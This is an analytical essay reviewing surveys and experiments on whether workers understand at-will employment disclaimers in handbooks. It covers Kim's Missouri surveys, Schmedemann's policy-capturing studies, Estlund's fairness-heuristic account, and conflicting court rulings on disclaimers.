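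Asking the same people twice can also bias the result in either direction. Some may have remembered their first answer and repeated it to be consistent, which would make the disclaimer look weaker than it was. Others may have noticed that the four questions in Part III were identical except for the employer's statement, and concluded that the statement was supposed to matter. This second effect was probably smaller for the disclaimer than for the promises, because the disclaimer question came first.

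The vignettes in Parts I and III differed in more than the employer's statement. In Part I, the employee had worked satisfactorily for an unspecified time. In Part III, he had done so "for several years", which makes the dismissal look harsher and might have led more people to call it unlawful. In the two questions about probation and just cause, he had also left another job because of what was in the manual. Part III omitted Part I's instruction that there was no formal agreement about the terms of employment, so respondents were freer to imagine one.

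These differences probably don't account for the main result. All four questions in Part III mentioned several years of service, and the share who answered "unlawful" was still 19 to 22 points lower with the disclaimer than with the other statements. That gap combines the effect of the disclaimer with any effect of the promises, so it can't replace a control group, but it suggests the disclaimer affected workers' answers.

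A more important limit is that the survey made the clause unusually easy to notice and remember. Kim quoted it by itself, in a question only a few lines long, and asked about its consequences immediately afterward. A new employee may see the same sentence once, among many pages about pay, holidays and discipline. Someone who has skimmed a manual as long as Toussaint's is less likely than Kim's respondents to have noticed the disclaimer, or to remember it when they are dismissed years later. The survey therefore probably overstates how much an ordinary handbook disclaimer corrects workers' beliefs.

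The vignettes also presented each statement separately, so respondents never saw a manual that promised just cause on one page and reserved the right to dismiss without cause on another. That combination leads to lawsuits over handbooks, and the responses don't show which statement people would believe if a document contained both.

### Misreading the clause or misjudging the law

Some of the 205 people who still answered "unlawful" may have misread the document, either by not taking in the clause or by thinking it a formality that the company didn't mean. Others may have understood what the company was claiming but wrongly believed that a court wouldn't allow it. Kim's question cannot distinguish between these groups.

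The 60 who started with the correct answer don't help to separate the two explanations. Someone in that group would have answered "lawful" whether they ignored the disclaimer or read and understood it. The 54 correct answers from this group are therefore weak evidence that they understood the clause.

Leaving aside those who switched by accident, the 68 workers who changed their answer seem to have thought that the law forbids the dismissal when the employer has said nothing, but permits it when the employer has reserved the right. They understood what a disclaimer does but were mistaken about the default rule. If Missouri adopted the just-cause default that Kim proposes, both their answers would be correct. Those of the 205 who understood the clause apparently thought of just cause as a right that an employer cannot remove with a sentence in a manual.

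That belief is wrong about the dismissal in the question, but it is an understandable reading of the clause. Taken literally, a right to dismiss people "for any reason" would include dismissing them for their race or for refusing to take part in illegal billing. The law forbids both regardless of the manual's wording, and nearly nine in ten of Kim's respondents knew that the illegal-billing dismissal was unlawful. A worker who knows that the clause cannot be taken literally still has to work out, without help from its wording, which dismissals it permits.

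Kim could have separated the explanations with two more questions, asking what the company was claiming the right to do and then whether a court would uphold that claim. The answers would have shown whether someone had misread the clause (the first answer was wrong) or misjudged the law (only the second was wrong). But she expected respondents with very different levels of education, so she kept the form short and easy to read and left out follow-up questions that depended on an earlier answer.

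A plainer or more prominent disclaimer would mainly help workers who had missed it, while those who thought it unenforceable would need to learn that the law allows dismissal without a reason. An employer can tell them this, but the clause in Kim's survey stated only what the company reserved the right to do.

### Whether workers see the terms before they accept

A disclaimer can affect a worker's decision to take a job only if she sees it before she accepts. In Part II of the survey, respondents reported what they had learned before accepting their most recent job. Almost 47% had not received a handbook or personnel manual, and about 53% had not received a written dismissal policy. These people either saw a disclaimer after they had made their decision or never saw one.

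Most of them did not get the missing information from conversation. Only 37.6% said the employer had told them about its dismissal policy in person, and 32.2% had heard from someone else whether the employer treated its staff fairly. Kim could not check whether what they heard was accurate or whether it influenced their choice.

At least some of the 51% who had a handbook beforehand must have come across an at-will clause. In Verkerke's survey of employers in five other states, published the year before Kim began her fieldwork, 52% expressly contracted for at-will employment. If reading such a clause at work had a large and lasting effect, one would expect fewer than 82.2% of respondents to have given the wrong answer in Part I. But Kim did not ask whether respondents' own handbooks contained a disclaimer, so her survey can't show how many had already been given one and missed, forgotten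 or disbelieved it.

Kim suggests another reason why workers may learn little from these documents. Workers who think the law already requires a good reason for dismissal have no motive to study their employer's policy on the subject, so those who most need the information may pay the least attention to it.

### Obligations that don't depend on a promise

Kim asked respondents to predict what a court would decide. Management researchers more often ask about the psychological contract, meaning what a person believes the other side owes them, whether or not the law requires it. A worker can believe that her employer owes her a good reason for dismissal while knowing that no court would require one.

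Whether such beliefs come from promises matters because a disclaimer works by denying that the employer has made one. Roehling (1997), in *Conceptualizing the Psychological Contract Construct*, surveyed 1,054 employed people, including managers, office staff and production workers, recruited from 21 sources. He randomly assigned them to one of three versions of a questionnaire. The first asked how far their employer was obligated to do each of 44 things, the second how far they expected it to, and the third how far it had promised to. The first defined an obligation as a duty imposed by law, society, promises or morality.

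The list included having "good cause" for firing the respondent and giving poor performers a chance to improve before firing them. Roehling and Wendy Boswell examined the same two beliefs in a 2004 study of at-will employees. People in the 1997 survey reported more obligations than promises. Those asked about obligations gave significantly higher average ratings on 35 of the 44 items, and those asked about promises did so on only three.

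These ratings should be compared with some caution, because "moderately" obligated and "moderately" promised may not be equivalent amounts. But Roehling also counted how many items each person rated above the bottom of the scale, and that count was lower for promises too. He concludes that workers' beliefs about what employers owe them are not based only on promises they think the employer has made.

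This result covers the list as a whole, so it doesn't establish where beliefs about dismissal come from. If those beliefs follow the same pattern, a disclaimer would leave part of them unchanged. An employee can accept a company's truthful statement that it has promised nothing and still think that decency requires a good reason for firing her. If asked what a court would decide, she might then base her answer on what she thinks is decent.

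People also distinguish what they are owed from what they expect. More educated respondents were slightly less likely to think their employer was obligated to provide what Roehling calls enriched work (a correlation of −0.11), but more likely to expect it (0.20). Similarly, an employee could read a disclaimer, accept that the company owes her nothing, and still expect it to treat her fairly because it usually has, as Hoffmann-La Roche's employees could. Neither Kim's question about a court nor Roehling's about obligations would fully measure this kind of reliance.

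A disclaimer can also change what workers believe an employer owes them. McKinney, Whitaker and Hindman (2012), in *Discharge Policy Information In The Job Offer Letter*, found that at-will disclaimers significantly reduced what recruits thought the employer owed them, even when the same letter also implied job security.

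## Experiments that vary handbook wording, company practice and legal information

McKinney and colleagues reached this result by varying whether a job offer letter implied that the job was secure and whether it contained an at-will disclaimer. Testing all four combinations let them measure the effects of the implied promise and the disclaimer separately. They could also see what happened when a letter contained both, whereas Kim had shown people only one or the other.

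Implying job security made the employer more attractive than the control letter did, but it had no discernible effect on what recruits thought the employer owed them. The disclaimer made the employer less attractive, whether or not the letter implied job security. These differences were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still have been small.

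Recruits may have already assumed that the employer had these obligations, much as most of Kim's respondents assumed that the law protected them, in which case the promise would have added nothing. The results would also fit if recruits thought the promise too vague to oblige the employer to do anything.

The disclaimer made the job less attractive, which bears on the dispute between Epstein and Kim. A recruit who already knew the at-will rule would learn nothing about her legal position from a sentence restating it, so the sentence shouldn't make the job look worse. The drop in attractiveness would make sense if recruits had assumed they would have more protection. It isn't conclusive, because even a well-informed recruit might suspect that an employer who mentions dismissal in an offer letter is unusually ready to dismiss people. Either way, employers have a reason to keep the disclaimer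 out of the offer letter and put it in a handbook, which many recruits don't receive before they accept the job.

### How policy capturing works

Policy capturing can test, in one experiment, how several features of a handbook promise affect the way people read it. Each person rates a series of vignettes whose details vary, and the researcher estimates from the ratings how much weight the person gave each detail. The "policy" is the rule the person follows in making these judgments, even if they can't put it into words.

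A vignette from Schmedemann's *Beyond Words* (2003) runs roughly as follows. A company has just dismissed an employee for poor performance. A company document states that anyone dismissed for this reason may discuss the decision with management, hearing the reasons and giving their own side. The company has nearly always given others this chance, but it did not give it to this employee. Co-workers have told the employee that the company can ignore the document if it wishes. The employee first read the document a year ago, after two years at the company.

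Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, that the employer had breached its legal contract with the employee and that it had violated its moral obligation. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Respondents rated both statements twice, first assuming the document was a handbook in a company without a union, then assuming it was a labor agreement with a union.

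Only the last three details of the story changed between vignettes. The company had either nearly always or never given other employees a hearing. Co-workers believed either that the company must keep the document's promises or that it could ignore them. The employee had first read the document at the job interview, a year ago, or last week, after the dismissal. Every respondent judged all twelve combinations of these details.

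In six of the vignettes, the company had nearly always given a hearing, and in the other six it never had. The two sets were otherwise identical, so the difference between their average ratings measures the effect of company practice. This design avoids asking people to explain their own decisions, which they often do badly.

Someone who reads twelve nearly identical stories will soon notice which sentences change, and may conclude that those sentences ought to matter. Policy capturing therefore measures how people weigh details they have noticed, and can't show how many would notice them in a long handbook. The size of an effect also depends on the versions the researcher chose, and "nearly always" and "never" are almost as far apart as company practice can be.

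### The wording of the promise

Schmedemann first used this method with Judi McLean Parks in their 1994 study of 51 graduate students, 169 undergraduates and 46 lawyers. The study mainly examined which features of a handbook promise lead people to think that it creates a legal or moral obligation, though it also included the questions about existing law that Kim criticized. According to Schmedemann's later summary, the strength of the promise's verb and the presence of a disclaimer had the most influence, while legal jargon, specific detail and a signature block had less. She didn't report effect sizes there, so the difference between the two groups of features could be large or small.

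The result for verbs suggests that readers respond to hedges within a promise as well as to a disclaimer attached to it. "The company will hold a hearing" commits the company to a hearing, while "the company may hold a hearing" does not. Because much of the hedging in AI safety policies is in the verbs, the 1994 study is more relevant to them than a test of disclaimers alone would be.

Courts put more emphasis on how definite a promise is. In a 1983 Minnesota case that Schmedemann describes, Pine River State Bank had dismissed an employee named Mettille for deficiencies in his loan files, and he claimed that the dismissal breached the bank's handbook. The bank had meant the handbook only as a source of information, but the state's supreme court held that the handbook's language counted for more than the bank's private intentions. The court found a passage on discipline definite enough to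 form a contract. The passage listed reprimands that would come before dismissal and stated that "in no instance" would the bank discharge anyone until its executive officer had reviewed the facts. A passage describing employment in banking as "very stable" was not definite enough.

The passage on discipline was both specific and firmly worded, so the case doesn't show which quality would matter more to an ordinary reader. In the 1994 experiment, the two were separate features, and respondents gave more weight to how firm the verb was than to how specific the promise was. If other readers do the same, a firm but vague promise, such as "we will always treat you fairly", may seem more binding to them than it would to a court.

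Kim's objection to the sample applies to these findings too, because people surveyed during related coursework may have just learned what a disclaimer does. The experiment is good evidence that people with some training can take a disclaimer into account, but weaker evidence that a typical new employee would.

### Whether the company had kept the promise before

The 2003 experiment kept the wording of the promise fixed and varied its context. Its 167 respondents were 89 graduate students of law and business, 23 human resource (HR) managers and 55 lawyers. The students, who had not yet studied the subject, imagined themselves as the dismissed employee. The HR managers answered from the company's side. Of the lawyers, 32 answered as the company's lawyer and 23 as the employee's.

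The table gives their average agreement that the employer had breached a legal contract in a company without a union.

| Detail in the vignette | Students as employees | HR managers | Employee's lawyers | Company's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company had nearly always given a hearing | 4.84 | 5.31 | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| Company had never given a hearing | 4.36 | 4.47 | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Co-workers thought the promises were binding | 4.66 | 5.11 | 4.56 | 4.62 |
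| Co-workers thought the company could ignore them | 4.54 | 4.68 | 4.28 | 4.44 |
| Employee read the document before being hired | 4.78 | 5.08 | 4.89 | 4.95 |
| Employee read it a year ago | 4.58 | 4.90 | 4.61 | 4.59 |
| Employee read it after the dismissal | 4.44 | 4.76 | 3.77 | 4.05 |

Company practice made a significant difference in all four groups. A record of giving hearings raised the average by about half a point among students and by 0.84 among HR managers. This is broadly in line with the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, which gives most weight to a contract's express terms and the next most to how the parties have carried it out.

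The company's past conduct in the vignettes was weaker evidence than the *Restatement* describes, because it involved other people and the dismissed employee had never agreed to it. Schmedemann offers two possible reasons why it still mattered. Respondents may have treated the conduct as a sign of how the company understood its own words, or they may have felt that the company should treat all its employees alike. Her averages don't distinguish between these reasons.

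When the company had never given anyone a hearing, every group's average was still slightly above neutral. Respondents apparently didn't think a company could cancel a written promise just by ignoring it, although the lawyers' averages, 4.07 and 4.08, were close to neutral.

Co-workers' opinions had little effect. Schmedemann made 16 comparisons, covering four groups, two kinds of workplace and two kinds of obligation. Only one difference was statistically significant, among HR managers judging the legal contract in a non-union company, and about one such result in 16 would be expected by chance. But all 16 differences were in the same direction, so co-workers' opinions may have had an influence too small to confirm in this study. Those opinions were about whether the company had to keep its promises. A co-worker's account of how the company had actually treated people would be evidence of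 its practice, which had more influence.

The timing results suggest that lawyers and laypeople think differently about reliance. An employee who first reads a document after losing her job can't have relied on it when she took or kept the job. When the employee read the document that late rather than before being hired, the average fell by 0.90 among the company's lawyers and 1.12 among the employee's lawyers, but by only 0.34 among students. The students still leaned toward finding a breach of contract. They seem to have thought that a company's written promise binds it even if the employee didn't know about the promise.

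The kind of document made the largest difference for most groups. Students' average agreement that the employer had breached a legal contract rose from 4.60 for a handbook to 5.70 for a labor agreement containing the same promise. The distinction was reasonable, since most labor agreements require just cause for dismissal and provide for an arbitrator to enforce them. However, respondents answered the two sets of questions one after the other. Schmedemann acknowledges that this presentation was "rather obvious," and it probably encouraged people to give different answers.

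The vignettes in the 2003 study contained no disclaimers, and the 1994 study compared only features of the text, so neither study can show what people conclude when a company disclaims a promise but has always kept it. Hoffmann-La Roche's employees would have been in that position if their manual had contained the disclaimer that the New Jersey court recommended.

### Legal and moral obligation

Students agreed more strongly that the employer had violated a moral obligation (5.38) than that it had breached a legal contract (4.60). For HR managers, the figures were 5.86 and 4.90. The managers answered on behalf of the company, yet gave the highest moral ratings of any group. Lawyers hardly distinguished between the two. The employee's lawyers averaged 4.53 for the moral obligation and 4.42 for the legal one, and the company's lawyers averaged 4.54 and 4.53. Schmedemann suggests that lawyers'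 training leads them to weigh both sides' interests and makes them slower to see a dispute as a moral matter.

Replacing the handbook with a labor agreement raised the students' moral rating only from 5.38 to 5.54, far less than it raised their legal rating. Schmedemann interprets this to mean that respondents had a fairly stable idea of how employers should treat people and thought that the law gives non-union workers less protection than that. Company practice was the only detail that significantly affected moral ratings in any group, and its effect was modest. Students still rated the moral violation at 5.24 when the company had never given anyone a hearing.

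These ratings are relevant to the suspicion that Kim's respondents judged whether dismissals were fair instead of whether they were lawful. Students in Schmedemann's study distinguished the two when asked about both. Kim asked only about the law, so respondents who felt strongly that a dismissal was wrong had nowhere else to say so. A separate question about fairness would have reinforced her instruction to predict a court's decision.

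### Telling people what the law is

DiMatteo, Bird and Colquitt (2011), in *Justice, Employment, and The Psychological Contract*, tested the effect of explaining dismissal law, which an at-will disclaimer doesn't do. Their 763 participants each read one of twelve dismissal scenarios. The scenarios differed in whether the employer had a fair reason, whether it followed a fair process, and how much information about dismissal law was included, if any. Participants then answered questions about their attitude to the company and their willingness to take legal action or retaliate.

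A fair reason and a fair process each significantly reduced people's readiness to retaliate and to sue. Each also improved attitudes toward the company, and DiMatteo and colleagues found that the two together improved them considerably more. Giving people significant information about the law in advance also made them less inclined to sue or retaliate.

Someone who learns that the law permits a dismissal has less to gain from going to court, so it makes sense that legal information would discourage people from suing. The effect on retaliation is more surprising, because a lawful dismissal can still be unfair. DiMatteo and colleagues explain this effect through the psychological contract, arguing that an employee who knew her legal position beforehand is less likely to feel that the employer has broken a commitment to her.

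The study measured what people said they would do, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed about the law. Verkerke had pointed out that very few employees who believe they have suffered race or sex discrimination sue, and took this as a sign that workers might underestimate their legal protection. Kim made a related objection, that people also decide whether to sue based on the cost, their access to a lawyer and their chances of success. That objection has less force here, because adding legal information to a scenario presumably did not change the cost of a lawsuit. However, people imagining a dismissal are not angry or short of money, and those who have really lost their jobs might respond less calmly to the same information.

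These results and those for job offer letters give employers conflicting incentives. Telling employees about the law may reduce the number who sue after a dismissal. But if it affects recruits in the same way as a disclaimer, it will also make the job less attractive to them.

### The apparent conflict with Kim's survey

Schmedemann concluded from her background questions that most respondents looked to the employment contract rather than the law for the right to a hearing. She cites Kim's surveys as contrary evidence. The experiment she ran with McLean Parks also found that disclaimers were among the strongest influences on readers, whereas 62.6% of Kim's respondents still called the dismissal unlawful after reading one.

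The background questions conflict with Kim's results less than they seem to, because they were about procedure, such as whether an employer must get an outside arbitrator's agreement, rather than whether it needs a good reason. The legal questions in the 1994 study were also about procedure.

Schmedemann's laypeople also credited employees with more procedural protection than her lawyers did. Both groups of lawyers agreed that an employer may fire a non-union employee without giving any opportunity to know or refute the reasons, with averages of 5.16 and 5.30. Students disagreed (2.66), and HR managers were close to neutral (3.77). Students also leaned slightly toward the view that an employer must explain its reasons (4.30). Both groups of lawyers rejected this, though Schmedemann notes that a Minnesota statute gives the students' view some support. Although the students were in graduate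 programs in law and business, they differed from the lawyers in the same direction as Kim's respondents differed from Missouri law.

The findings on disclaimers are compatible because the studies covered different questions. Schmedemann and McLean Parks asked whether a handbook promise creates an obligation, while Kim asked whether a dismissal is lawful. A worker who thinks the law requires just cause regardless of what the company promises can accept that a disclaimer cancels the handbook promise and still believe that dismissal without just cause is unlawful.

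This makes it more plausible that many of the 205 people who still answered "unlawful" after Kim's disclaimer had understood it and misjudged the law. The support is limited, because the people who responded to disclaimers in the 1994 experiment had much more education than Kim's respondents, about 45% of whom had at most a high school diploma. Some of Kim's respondents may have found the disclaimer hard to follow. But the better-educated people in her survey did only slightly better on the law, so the different questions probably explain more of the gap between the studies than education does.

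The answer format also affects how much change a study can detect. On Schmedemann's seven-point scale, students' average answer fell from 4.84 to 4.36 because the company had never given hearings. Both averages are above the neutral point, so a question with only two answers, like Kim's, might have shown little change. A disclaimer could therefore be one of the strongest influences in a policy-capturing study without changing most people's answers in a survey like Kim's.

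Kim proposes that, under a just-cause default, an employer who wants to dismiss at will should have to explain what workers are giving up. DiMatteo and colleagues' results give this proposal some support, since the legal information they provided affected what people said they would do. But they measured willingness to sue and retaliate, so their results don't show how many people would correctly answer Kim's question about a dismissal without cause after such an explanation.

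## Why the belief persists, and whether it is reasonable

The people in DiMatteo and colleagues' experiment responded to the legal information researchers gave them. Most workers never get such an explanation and have to learn the law from experience, which seems to teach them little. Kim tested this in a 1999 article using a regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with a person's score while holding the others constant. Former union members, for example, may also have worked longer than other people, and a simple comparison of scores could not separate union membership from time worked.

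The test started from a rational-actor model, in which people learn a rule when they have a motive and an opportunity. None of the kinds of work experience that should have mattered under that model made a significant difference. The result for people who had hired and fired others is perhaps the most surprising, since they had both a motive and an opportunity to learn the rule. Pedersen (2008), in *A Subjective Approach to Contracts?*, quotes Kim's conclusion that workers' beliefs are "not only systematically erroneous, but also resistant to change". The claim that they resist change goes a little further than the regression, which compares different people and doesn't follow anyone's beliefs over time.

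### Confusing fairness with law

Kim argues that workers infer the law from what is normal and fair. Employers generally have a reason for dismissing someone, and most people think it wrong to dismiss anyone without one. In Estlund's summary, workers apply a "fairness heuristic", a rule of thumb that "the law prohibits what fairness forbids". Once they hold this belief, they notice evidence that confirms it and overlook evidence against it.

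Even a worker without this bias would see little evidence against the belief. Estlund thinks that employers hardly ever fire people for no reason, that they usually have a good business reason, and that most of the bad reasons are illegal anyway. Many of the fired workers in Tung and Sonn's survey would dispute that, but a worker in Missouri still sees colleagues lose their jobs for lateness or poor work, much as she would in Montana. The two states differ in what a court would do about an unfair dismissal, and few workers ever see such a case go to court. A worker fired on a pretext learns that her employer treated her badly, but unless she consults a lawyer, she may never learn that the law allowed it. This would explain why having been fired made no difference to people's scores.

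The fairness heuristic would also explain why answers barely differed among three states with different laws, and why workers in Hertel-Fernandez's survey overstated their protection on matters other than dismissal. Schmedemann's students did distinguish legal from moral obligations, so people apparently don't treat law and fairness as the same thing. But they may judge by fairness when they don't know the law.

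If workers reason this way, that would help explain why disclaimers change so few minds, since a sentence in a manual doesn't make an unfair dismissal fair. In Kim's later survey, 63.4% of respondents in Missouri, 67.9% in California and 69.6% in New York still called the cost-cutting dismissal unlawful after reading the disclaimer. Estlund adds that workers may ignore a claimed right to dismiss "for any reason" as bluster, because they know the law limits it. She compares the claim to shop and restaurant signs asserting "the right to refuse service to anyone".

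### Employers who act as if they need a reason

Estlund's main addition to Kim's account is that employers' own practices may sustain the belief. Many medium-sized and large firms let employees challenge a dismissal at a hearing before a company official who is supposed to be fairly impartial. These procedures typically don't limit the grounds for dismissal, because a promise to dismiss only for cause could support a contract claim. A lawyer would distinguish a right to a hearing from a right to be dismissed only for cause, but an employee may wonder why a company would hold a hearing about its reasons if it didn't need any. Estlund suggests that employees see these procedures working and give them more weight than a two-sentence disclaimer in a handbook they keep in a drawer.

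The Constitution gives a government employee a right to a hearing over her dismissal only if the state needs a reason to dismiss her. A private employee who infers from a hearing that her company needs a reason is making the same connection between hearings and reasons. Her conclusion isn't foolish, though it is wrong in most states.

Fear of lawsuits helps explain why firms offer hearings while disclaiming any duty to have a reason. Edelman and colleagues (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, studied how personnel specialists and lawyers shaped employers' understanding of implied-contract claims. Estlund reports their finding that personnel specialists exaggerated the threat, and notes that the specialists had an interest in doing so because their value to a firm depends on preventing lawsuits. A rare large verdict against another company seems to confirm the danger, and a firm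 that is never sued can credit its advisers.

Personnel specialists recommended both disclaimers and internal hearings. The two protect the employer against different risks, although they look contradictory to an employee. A disclaimer is a fairly reliable defense against contract claims, but not against claims of discrimination or retaliation. A hearing may catch a decision that looks discriminatory before it leads to a lawsuit, and it may later persuade a court that the employer was fair. When the specialists began telling employers that fair procedures would help them in court, no legal doctrine supported this advice, but courts later partly adopted the idea, especially in harassment cases. Estlund notes that it remains unclear whether internal hearings reduce the number of lawsuits.

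Employers seem to have changed their behavior in response to the risk. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2002) compared employment changes in states whose courts adopted exceptions to the at-will rule with changes elsewhere. They found that the implied-contract exception reduced the share of the population in work by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, and that the short-term effect was largest for women, younger people and less-skilled workers. These figures suggest that employers took handbook claims seriously, but they don't show whether employers overestimated the risk.

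Estlund admits that she has no empirical evidence that employers' conduct reinforces workers' mistake. She suggests checking whether the mistake is more common among people who have worked for large companies, which are more likely to have grievance procedures. Schmedemann offers some indirect support, since her respondents were more willing to find a breach of contract when the company had usually given other employees a hearing. But Kim found that past union representation made no significant difference to what workers believed, even though workers with union experience have often seen grievance procedures that do require a good reason for firing. This is only weak evidence against Estlund, because unions may also teach their members how little protection they would have without a contract, and the two effects could cancel out. Grievance procedures also can't explain why people who have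 never worked anywhere with one believe they have just-cause protection, but Estlund claims only that employers' conduct may reinforce a belief workers already hold.

### What employers gain from the mistake

Estlund objects that the present law lets employers "have it both ways", benefiting when workers feel secure while keeping the power to dismiss them. *Just Cause for Trust* (2022) reports that employees who trust their employer are generally more productive, effective and cooperative, and that they trust it less when it doesn't offer adequate job security. Befort lists other benefits employers seek from handbooks, including better morale, a good image in the community and a workforce less likely to form a union.

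The mistake also means that when employers have workers waive job security, they "pay nothing to buy it back", as Estlund puts it. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. A worker who thinks she has a right to be fired only for just cause should therefore demand a lot to give it up. But if she doesn't believe that signing a disclaimer gives up anything, she will ask for nothing in return.

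Estlund therefore shares Kim's concern that a one-sentence disclaimer could defeat a just-cause default. She prefers a right to just cause that workers can waive only if they understand what they are giving up. In a mild version, the employer would have to explain the right clearly and get the worker's signature. A stricter version would borrow from the federal rules for waiving age-discrimination claims. The employer might also have to disclose how many people it had dismissed in the past five years, give the worker time to consult a lawyer, and offer something of value in exchange.

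Most workers would still have to sign or look for another job, but an employer that insisted on the waiver would lose whatever it had gained from their false sense of security. Estlund thinks it may be a toss-up whether the benefits would exceed the costs if only the interests of employers and their employees counted.

Estlund's argument holds only if believing in legal protection makes workers feel secure, which the surveys don't establish. She also offers a more cynical reading of Kim's results, in which workers think unfair dismissal is illegal but expect employers to get away with it. This would explain why many workers fear losing their jobs if they defy their employer, even though they think the law is on their side. If this reading is right, employers gain less loyalty from the mistake than Estlund's main argument implies. The mistake would still discourage bargaining, because workers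 who don't trust the courts would see little value in a written promise of job security.

### Whether the mistake harms workers

Jesse Rudy defended at-will employment in a 2002 paper. In a passage that Pedersen quotes, he acknowledges that the traditional economic defense assumes employees know the law and that the evidence "strongly suggests" they don't. His title, *What They Don't Know Won't Hurt Them*, makes a different case for the rule, that workers' ignorance is harmless.

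Estlund sets out one argument that the belief is reasonable, which she calls the "realist" reading, although she doesn't fully accept it. Employers who fear discrimination claims find it impractical to reserve hearings and reviews for the employees most likely to bring such claims, so they extend these procedures to everyone. Most employees of large firms therefore have some protection against unfair dismissal in practice, and although they misunderstand the law, they are nearly right about how their employer will treat them. Telling them the truth might demoralize them without making their jobs any safer. In this reading, unlike in Rock and Wachter's defense, the norm of fair dismissal survives partly because employers fear lawsuits.

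Defenders of the rule can also cite Autor and colleagues' results. If courts made workers' beliefs true by enforcing more promises of job security, some people might not find work at all.

But the protection Estlund describes is weakest for the workers who can least afford to lose their jobs. Employers have less reason to take precautions with low-paid employees who can't pay for a lawsuit. Internal hearings are least likely to work when a company is deliberately retaliating against someone. Even a worker who is never dismissed can lose income if she turns down a better-paid job because she wrongly thinks the law protects her present one. The belief that ignorance is harmless is therefore much more plausible for someone at a large firm with a working grievance procedure than for a janitor at a small one.

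The at-will rule can also harm people outside the employment relationship. An employer that needs no reason to fire someone can more easily hide a bad reason, so an employee who knows about fraud or a safety violation takes a greater risk by reporting it. Correcting workers' beliefs would reduce this harm only if better-informed workers then obtained more protection.

### Contract law's objective test

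Whether a mistake is reasonable is a separate question from whether it is harmful. Contract law has a test of reasonableness for promises. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* defines a promise as an expression of intention made in such a way "as to justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made". Lawyers call this test objective because neither side's private thoughts are decisive. Courts ask what a sensible person in the employee's position would have concluded from what she knew or had reason to know. An employer can therefore be liable for words and conduct that reasonably conveyed a commitment, even if it never meant to make one, but an employee can't enforce a promise that only she read into the handbook.

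What a reader has reason to know depends on the context. An employee has reason to know what a handbook says in large print on the first page, but perhaps not what it says in one sentence near the end. A personnel manager has reason to know what "at will" means, while a warehouse packer may not. The *Restatement of Employment Law*, which Befort discusses, makes an employer's policy binding if, "reasonably read in context", it limits the employer's power to dismiss. Its commentary mentions three considerations: whether there is a prominent disclaimer, how the employer distributed the document, and whether the workplace usually relies on individual agreements. Befort complains that it doesn't explain how much weight to give a disclaimer, which is the most important question in practice.

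The objective test applies to what an employer's words and conduct conveyed, so it doesn't help a worker who simply assumed that Missouri law requires just cause, however understandable her assumption. Much of what Kim found therefore falls outside the test. Kim's findings become relevant when a worker reads a handbook with that assumption in mind and takes, for example, a promise of a hearing as confirming a protection she thought she already had.

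### The case for letting a plain disclaimer decide

In states that treat a handbook as a contractual offer, a clear and conspicuous disclaimer means that the employer has offered nothing, so a judge can reject an employee's claim without a jury. The reasoning is that someone who reads a plain statement that the company promises nothing has reason to know it.

A practical argument also supports this rule. If widespread disbelief were enough to cancel a disclaimer, even the clearest wording would not preserve an employer's power to dismiss at will. Pedersen takes Kim's findings seriously but warns that too loose a definition of "reasonable" could make it nearly impossible for employers and workers to reach agreements that suit both. She also doubts that workers as a group would benefit if courts treated them as incompetent to make contracts.

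Even under this rule, courts disagree about what counts as conspicuous. Estlund cites an Alaska case in which a one-sentence disclaimer in an 85-page manual failed because it wasn't conspicuous. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a two-sentence disclaimer in a 53-page manual without asking whether it was prominent.

### The case for weighing it against other evidence

A clear disclaimer may still leave the reader uncertain if the rest of the handbook describes in mandatory language what the company will do before dismissing anyone. Some courts treat a handbook that combines specific promises with a disclaimer as ambiguous and ask a jury to decide what it means.

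Other courts use promissory estoppel, a doctrine that enforces some promises because people have relied on them. They may treat a disclaimer as only one piece of evidence. In 1988, a Colorado appeals court held that an employee could enforce a handbook's dismissal procedures despite a disclaimer. To do so, he would have to prove that the employer should have expected employees to treat the manual as a commitment, that he had reasonably relied on the procedures to his detriment, and that enforcing them was the only way to avoid injustice.

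Promissory estoppel has drawbacks for employees too. Some courts require each employee to prove that she relied on a specific passage, which is difficult and can give two people with the same handbook different rights. Other courts accept evidence that the workforce in general relied on it. An employee who wins may recover only what she lost by relying on the promise, which can be much less than the value of the job.

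The kind of promise also matters. In *Employer's Handbook Created Contract Despite Disclaimer*, Achille (2021) reports that the Minnesota Supreme Court decided a handbook's disclaimer did not let an employer refuse to pay a former employee for paid time off. Courts are also reluctant to let an employer take back earned vacation pay by revising its handbook. They don't extend this protection to job security. Befort quotes the Supreme Court of California's observation that no court had treated a job-security policy as a vested right for private employees. A promise of job security is about how the company will behave in the future, so an employee can't finish earning it the way they can finish earning a week's vacation.

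### Similar handbooks, opposite rulings

Pedersen read more than a hundred cases about handbooks and disclaimers and selected six pairs with similar facts and opposite results. She concluded that courts ruling for the employer usually ask what the employer intended by including the disclaimer, while courts ruling for the employee ask what the whole handbook led employees to expect.

In *Dillon v. Champion Jogbra* (2002), the company had stated on the first page of its handbook that it could dismiss anyone at any time, with or without cause. It had also adopted progressive discipline, a system of increasingly serious warnings before dismissal, and promised to carry it out in "a fair and consistent manner". The Vermont Supreme Court thought that together these sent employees "mixed messages" and that the company's elaborate procedures were inconsistent with at-will employment. It also noted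 that a company might be free to choose its reasons for dismissal and still have to follow the procedures it had promised.

The Mississippi Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Byrd v. Imperial Palace* (2001). The handbook in that case also combined an at-will disclaimer with a procedure for challenging a dismissal, and Byrd argued that the company had ignored her timely request for a hearing. The court held that the disclaimer preserved the employer's right to dismiss her, but it didn't discuss how an employee would understand the disclaimer and the procedure together.

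Pedersen found the same contrast in two cases about healthcare employers. In *Strass v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2000), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals read the manual as a whole and held that a jury could find a contract in its discipline policy. In *Acevedo v. Ledgecrest Health Care* (2001), a nursing home had fired assistants who came back late from a ten-minute break. The Connecticut court analyzed only the disclaimer and didn't mention which parts of the handbook the assistants had relied on.

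But the wording in these two cases also differed. Kaiser's manual described itself as "not a contract, but rather a statement of intention", which might suggest that the company planned to do what the manual described. Ledgecrest's said plainly that the company could fire anyone for any reason the law didn't forbid. The Connecticut assistants had less reason to expect protection, so even a court that considered employees' expectations might have ruled against them.

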